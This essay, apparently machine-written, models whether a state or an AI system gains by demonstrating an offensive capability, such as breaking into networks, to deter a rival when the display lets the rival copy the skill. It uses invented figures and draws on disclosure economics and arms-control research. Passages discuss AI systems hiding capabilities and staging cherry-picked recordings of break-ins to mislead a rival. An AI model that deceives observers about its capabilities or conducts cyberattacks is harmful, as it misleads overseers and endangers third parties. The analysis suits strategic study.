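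AI systems leak less in some ways. A state that uses a weapon abroad risks leaving one behind, as the United States did when a secret stealth helicopter crashed in the raid that killed Osama bin Laden. An AI that attacks over a network can stay on its owner's computers. The target may record its commands or capture a program it leaves behind, as Chinese groups may have done with American cyber tools, but it does not get the model's weights. A theft of the weights would be the closest equivalent to the Soviet Union getting three B-29s to copy.

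AI's reliance on scarce chips also limits copying, because governments can restrict sales of advanced chips much as they restrict sales of centrifuge parts. Digital technologies can spread more easily than earlier ones, but Montgomery still expects AI and other emerging technologies to have only a small effect on the spread of nuclear weapons, because of such efforts and the difficulty of adopting new technology.

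His forecast concerns nuclear weapons and may not carry over to skills that exist only in software. A rival needs far fewer chips to run one copy of a model against a single important target than to attack thousands of networks at once. A chip shortage would therefore do more to limit how widely a rival uses a copied capability than to prevent its use.

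## How leakage changes the choice between showing and hiding

A demonstrator can lose part of its lead to a rival that copies it and still come out ahead if the demonstration prevents a greater loss. Whether it comes out ahead depends on how likely an attack was without the demonstration, how much leaks, and how soon the rival can use it. A simple model combines these factors.

### Weighing an attack against a lost lead

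Let p₀ be the chance that the rival attacks if the demonstrator shows nothing, p₁ the chance that it attacks after a display, and D the damage an attack would do. The benefit of showing is

B = (p₀ − p₁) × D

The cost depends on the lead. V is what the lead is worth to the demonstrator, H is how long it would have lasted without a display, k is the share of it that leaks, and t is the time the rival needs to turn what it saw into a working copy:

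C = k × V × (H − t) / H

The fraction accounts for the time the rival needs to copy the capability, during which the demonstrator keeps its whole lead. If the lead would have lasted 12 months and copying takes 3, the leak does harm for only 9 of those months. If copying takes longer than the lead would have lasted, C is zero, because the rival would have developed the capability sooner on its own. Showing is better when B is greater than C.

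The following numbers are invented. A display cuts the chance of attack from 0.3 to 0.1, and D and V are both 100, so B is 20 in every row.

| Demonstrator | k | H | t | C | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A state that shows a weapon | 0.1 | 10 years | 5 years | 5 | Show |
| An AI system that shows every command | 0.5 | 12 months | 3 months | 37.5 | Hide |
| An AI system that shows only a verified result | 0.05 | 12 months | 3 months | 3.75 | Show |

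The state has a low k because engineers can learn little from seeing a weapon on parade. Recorded commands, by contrast, can go almost straight into training data. In the last row, a neutral party might run the test and report only whether the break-in succeeded.

Setting B equal to C gives the break-even k, the largest share of the lead that the demonstrator can afford to leak:

k = (B / V) × H / (H − t)

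For the state this is 0.2 × 10/5 = 0.40, and for the AI system it is 0.2 × 12/9, or about 0.27. The state can leak more before hiding becomes the better choice, because copying takes up half of its lead instead of a quarter. A short lead is not a disadvantage in itself, since the threshold depends only on the ratio of t to H. Most of the difference between the first two rows comes from k. A state with a k of 0.5 would lose 25 and hide, while an AI system with a k of 0.1 would lose 7.5 and show.

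Even if the rival could copy instantly, the break-even k would fall only to 0.2. With these numbers, a demonstrator that leaks less than a fifth of its lead should show its capability however long copying takes. If copying takes longer than 80% of the lead, showing is still the better choice even when everything leaks.

The demonstrator will rarely know k, however. Suppose k is equally likely to be 0.05, if the rival's model is too weak to learn from one recording, or 0.5, if that model already has most of the skill. The average k is 0.275, which makes the expected loss 20.6, so hiding is very slightly better.

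The model treats k and p₁ as separate, but the details that convince a rival often also teach it how to copy the capability. If the AI system announced only that a network had been compromised, k might be 0.05, but a suspicious rival might lower its chance of attacking only from 0.3 to 0.28. B would then be 2, less than the 3.75 lost through leakage. The model also leaves out countermeasures, which would be a further disadvantage of showing, and the harm to third parties if the rival uses the copied capability against them.

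### Proof that competitors can use

Economists have studied a similar problem among firms since at least the early 1980s. *Innovation and Communication* (Bhattacharya and Ritter, 1983) models firms that compete in research, one of which wants to convince others that it knows something promising. It can do so only through signals that also give its competitors useful information, which lowers the value of what it knows. In an earlier abstract (Bhattacharya and Ritter, 1980), the firm does this because it needs to sell new shares to finance an investment.

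Investors don't usually build competing products, so a firm might try showing them its evidence in confidence. A demonstrator that wants to deter an attack can't do this, because the rival it needs to convince is also the one that would copy the capability.

*The Effects of Disclosure Regulation of an Innovative Firm* (Jansen, 2005) analyses a case in which the competitor a firm wants to influence can also copy it. Two firms sell the same product, and the price falls as they produce more. One of them may have found a cheaper way to make it. If it proves this, its competitor expects it to produce a lot and cuts its own production. But the proof also lets the competitor achieve a share κ of the cost saving, which leads the competitor to produce more.

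Jansen's κ corresponds roughly to k, and his firm has a break-even point too. It gains from disclosure only if

κ < (1 − q) / 2

where q is the probability, in the competitor's eyes, that a silent firm has made the innovation. A competitor that already suspects the innovation has already cut its output, so proof has less left to achieve. Suppose the competitor starts with an estimate of 0.4. If silence tells it nothing, q stays at 0.4 and the firm discloses only when less than 30% of the saving leaks. If the competitor takes silence as proof that there was no innovation, q is zero and the firm discloses at anything up to 50%. Below 30% the firm always discloses and above 50% it never does, but in between either can happen, depending on how the competitor interprets silence.

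The same reasoning suggests that an AI system already known to be good at breaking into networks would gain less from proving it. In the first model, its reputation would have lowered p₀ before it showed anything.

### Inspections that reveal too much

States face a related problem when they try to prove that they are not building weapons. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states spend so much on arms when agreed limits would leave both sides better off. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other would cheat. Inspectors could catch cheating if they had enough access, but Coe and Vaynman argue that the need to grant this access often prevents an agreement.

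In their model, one state might arm and another wants to check that it doesn't. Inspections have to reveal enough to make cheating too risky, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather use what it has learned in a war or an arms race than keep the deal. If the inspecting state needs to see more than the other can safely reveal, no deal is possible. Without this conflict, a deal is always possible in the model, even if cheating would bring a huge advantage.

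Iraq's dispute with the United States before the 2003 war is one of their main cases. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, and proving this would have helped both sides. But inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security service that protected him, while the United States was trying to overthrow him. The CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams. Saddam therefore obstructed the inspections that would have best shown that the programmes had stopped.

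The treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles succeeded because negotiators found a way to reveal less. The Americans first proposed inspections at almost any missile site at any time, then concluded that they could not accept such inspections on their own territory. They later designed a sensor for a missile factory to show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. In the first model's terms, the sensor kept k low without making the evidence much less convincing.

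Most of the secrets in these cases concerned weaknesses an enemy could attack, not skills it could acquire. The missile talks came closer to leakage, because the Americans also feared that Soviet inspectors would learn about U.S. stealth technology and industrial processes.

### Disclosure that depends on the other side's promises

A demonstrator might reveal more if its rival first made a binding promise not to exploit what it saw. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) examines what would be possible if two computer agents could make and verify such promises.

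In one example, a country offers its rival a share of a disputed territory and goes to war if the rival refuses. It doesn't know whether the rival's army is strong or weak, or which of two places is the rival's weak point. It could launch a surprise attack on one of them, but a wrong guess would hurt it more than a right guess would help, so it doesn't attack when the two places are equally likely. Inspectors sent to measure the army's strength would also find the weak point. If the first country thinks the rival is unlikely enough to be strong, it makes a low offer. A strong rival stays silent and refuses, and they fight.

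DiGiovanni and Clifton's remedy is to let each side choose a program that examines the other side's program before deciding what to disclose and how to act. The strong country's program would open its bases only to a program that would make a fair offer and not exploit the weak point. They prove that the two sides could then reach any feasible outcome that gives each side at least what it could secure if the other tried to punish it, including every such outcome that avoids the waste of war.

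If each program simulates the other to see whether it will cooperate, neither ever decides. One solution is to make each program cooperate unconditionally with a small probability. This ends the chain of simulations but gives a cheating program a small chance to exploit the other.

A rival that can read a program may also learn the secrets the program was meant to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore suggest placing copies of both AI agents in a secure box. The copies could inspect each other fully but report only what both sides had agreed to disclose, and the box would delete its contents if a copy tried to send out more. *Conditional Recall* (2025) imagines a human version in which generals tour each other's bases, settle their dispute and then forget what they saw. Generals can't forget on demand, but a developer can delete a copy of an AI model that has watched a display.

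If such a box worked, a rival could verify a skill without keeping any training data, and k would be close to zero. This is an inference, since the paper deals with private information in general, not copied skills. A promise not to copy would have to bind the rival's developers as well as the AI agent that made it, because they could train a different model on the recording. With the box, no such promise is needed because the recording never leaves it.

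DiGiovanni and Clifton say that today's institutions and AI systems lack the abilities their framework requires. They also warn that separately developed AI agents might not understand each other's commitments. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) repeats that concern and adds that requiring agents to reveal their source code may be impractical.

### What a rival can conclude from silence

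If displays had no drawbacks and could not be faked, only the weakest would hide. Suppose a demonstrator's strength is equally likely to be 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100, and its rival assumes that a silent demonstrator has the average strength of all silent ones. If nobody showed anything, that average would be 60, so demonstrators with strengths of 80 and 100 would gain by showing. The average of the remaining three would be 40, so the one with 60 would gain by showing too, and then the one with 40 would show for the same reason. The rival could then safely conclude that a silent demonstrator has a strength of 20.

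Economists call this process unravelling, and Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published an analysis of it in 1981. A cost of disclosure does not necessarily stop it, and *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) describes the belief that it does as a common mistake. If every display in the example cost 5, all but the weakest demonstrator would still show. At a cost of 15, the demonstrator with a strength of 40 would stay silent too, but observers could still infer weakness from silence.

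The strongest demonstrator may have the most to lose from leakage. Gill (2004), in *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results*, models a race in which the leader can reveal interim results to persuade a follower to quit, but doing so also closes part of the gap between them. When competition for customers is weak and finishing the work is moderately expensive, the leader abandons poor results, reveals promising ones, and keeps very good ones secret unless disclosure leaks little. Anton and Yao (2004), in *Little patents and big secrets*, similarly find that inventors patent and fully disclose small advances but rely mainly on secrecy for the largest ones when legal protection is weak.

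The next table adds leakage of this kind to the five demonstrators. The figures are again invented.

| Strength | Lost through leakage if shown | Left after showing |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 40 | 1 | 39 |
| 60 | 2 | 58 |
| 80 | 10 | 70 |
| 100 | 50 | 50 |

Suppose the rival expects only the demonstrators with strengths of 60 and 80 to show. It then assumes that a silent demonstrator has a strength of 53, the average of 20, 40 and 100. The strongest demonstrator prefers this to the 50 it would have after a display, so it hides. The two weakest also hide, because being grouped with the strongest makes them look stronger than they are. Those with 60 and 80 do better by showing, so the rival's expectation is correct. A silent demonstrator could therefore be the strongest of the five or one of the two weakest.

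If the rival instead takes silence to mean a strength of 20, everyone stronger than that shows what they can do, including the strongest, and the rival's expectation is again correct. The same leakage can therefore produce secrecy or openness. Bertomeu and colleagues find that under mild conditions their model has an outcome with some withholding, even when full disclosure is also possible. Their rule for choosing between outcomes favours the one in which the audience thinks most highly of those who stay silent. Here, that is the outcome where the strongest hides.

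In their model, the audience also doesn't know how much disclosure would cost. A firm's cost might be high, for example, because competitors could easily replicate its technology. When Bertomeu and colleagues applied the model to companies' earnings forecasts, they estimated costs that were high on average and varied widely. Similarly, a rival that sees an AI system decline to demonstrate a skill can't tell whether the system lacks the skill or has one that would be easy to copy.

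Misreading a refusal to show capabilities can do harm. Senior American officials took Iraq's resistance to inspections as evidence that it was hiding weapons, although some intelligence analysts suggested that Iraq might be resisting to protect the regime. Britain refused inspections between the world wars because its Admiralty warned that they could reveal dangerously low stocks of war material. France would then have had reason to doubt that Britain could keep its promise to help defend it.

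Staying silent can even deter a rival. In another of Gill's cases, competition is strong and finishing the work is moderately expensive. The follower assumes that a silent leader is still in the race, so many followers quit without seeing anything. Showing a capability would then add no deterrence and would only help the follower.

Demonstrators can also change what rivals infer from silence by setting a policy in advance. Jansen compares a firm that decides whether to disclose after learning how its research went with one that must decide beforehand. At some levels of leakage, the first firm discloses but the second conceals. When successful firms disclose, competitors can infer that silent firms have failed. A firm that doesn't yet know whether it will succeed takes that harm into account. For the same reason, an AI developer might refuse ever to demonstrate break-ins, so that a rival can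 infer nothing from its refusal in a particular dispute.

### Why leakage does not make a display convincing

A costly action such as mobilising troops can signal strength because a weaker actor might be unwilling to take it. Leakage has the opposite effect, because a demonstrator that is bluffing about its skill has little that its rival lacks, so V and C are both close to zero. If a bluffer could stage a convincing break-in with a planted password, it would be more willing to do so than a demonstrator with a real skill would be to show it. A rival would therefore be wrong to reason that "they would not give this away unless they were strong".

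The performance itself convinces an audience, but it may prove less than it appears to. Suppose an AI system succeeds at a certain kind of break-in once in 200 attempts. If it makes 1,000 attempts in private, it has a 99% chance of at least one success that it can record and show. A single live attempt at an agreed time would almost certainly fail. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) study a sender that announces one test, then runs more in private and reveals only the results it likes. They find that the sender does worse than if it could commit to showing every result, provided that selective reporting could help the sender and the audience is sufficiently unsure how many tests the sender can run.

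A live display with an agreed number of attempts would help an honest demonstrator more than an impressive recording would. The live display need not leak more than the recording if the rival learns only how many attempts succeeded.

### When the rival gives up before it can copy

One objection to the model is that deterrence works immediately, while copying takes time. A demonstrator that expects an attack this week might put p₀, the chance of attack, at 0.9. If a display would cut that chance to 0.1, B is 80. The AI system in the example would lose only 75 if its whole lead leaked, so in this kind of emergency it should show what it can do.

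Gill's race supports a stronger version of the objection. When finishing the work is expensive and competition is not too weak, there is an outcome in which the leader discloses whenever it continues, however much leaks, because disclosure always makes the follower quit before it can use what it learned. In the example with a k of 0.5, showing would be better than hiding if the chance that the rival went on to copy the skill were below 53% (20 divided by 37.5).

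But Gill's follower quits for good because continuing would be expensive. Gill finds that when costs are low, disclosure cannot drive the follower out and may help it, so the leader keeps its results secret. A rival AI with a recording of a break-in is probably closer to the low-cost case. The s1 team's fine-tuning took 26 minutes, and if the rival called off an attack in March, its developers could still train it on the recording in April.

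The display would also be worth less than 20 if it only postponed the attack until the copy was ready. If the danger is spread evenly over the 12 months and the display reduces it only for the first 3, B falls to 5, and the break-even k for the AI system drops from about 0.27 to about 0.07. The objection is therefore strongest when the dispute is urgent and unlikely to return.

### When the leader improves faster than it leaks

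A fast-moving leader loses less by revealing a skill that it will soon surpass. Suppose progress is so quick that the lead shown in the display is worth only 40 instead of 100. The AI system's break-even k then rises to (20/40) × 12/9, or about 0.67. With a k of 0.5, it would lose 15 and gain 20 by showing the recording, so it should now show what it should have hidden before.

Ford may have reasoned this way when it disclosed a great deal about its moving assembly line without legal protection. Anton and Yao suggest that it did so partly to show competitors that it could make cars more cheaply than they could. Ford's motive is uncertain, but such openness makes sense for a company that expects to stay ahead anyway.

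A single display reveals one version of a skill, and the leader may have a better version by the time its rival has copied it. Repeated displays are riskier. If the leader shows each new version and the rival can fully copy it within three months, the leader is never more than three months ahead, no matter how fast it improves. That may be enough, but a leader that could otherwise have been a year ahead loses nine months of its lead.

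An outdated skill can also remain dangerous. A rival with last year's break-in skill can still use it on any network that hasn't improved its defences since then, whereas a company selling last year's product may lose its customers. If any of those networks belong to the demonstrator, or to third parties it cares about, the loss may be well above what a lead worth 40 implies.

### When copying makes the two sides equal

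The model assumes that every part of a lead is worth keeping. But if equal rivals were less likely to fight, some leakage would benefit the demonstrator. Political scientists have long disagreed about whether an even balance of power discourages war or encourages it.

In Fearon's $100 dispute, war is worth $50 to the demonstrator and $10 to its rival before any copying, and $30 to each after copying evens the odds. The total is $60 in both cases, so the two sides together gain $40 by settling. Parity therefore does not by itself cause war in this example, as long as both sides agree about the odds.

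The change from one balance to the other is more dangerous. The demonstrator would get $50 on average by fighting today. Once its rival has the skill, the demonstrator might have to accept as little as $30, and the rival can't credibly promise to offer more when it no longer has to. So the demonstrator could have a reason to attack before the copy works, even if it meant the display to keep the rival from attacking. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state may likewise start a war or an arms race to limit a coming shift in power.

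A display also gives the rival better information, which can be a reason to show a capability. *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation* (2026) models a contest in which each side waits for the other to concede and both risk disaster. In this model, more accurate information about how much each side values winning makes a peaceful end more likely. The result does not cover displays that also change the rival's strength, as leakage can.

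Parity would need a large effect to change the decision in the second row of the first table. Showing lost that AI system 37.5 and gained it 20, a net loss of 17.5. If a later attack would again do damage worth 100, parity would have to reduce the chance of one by another 17.5 percentage points for showing to break even. If parity made an attack more likely, the case for hiding would be even stronger.
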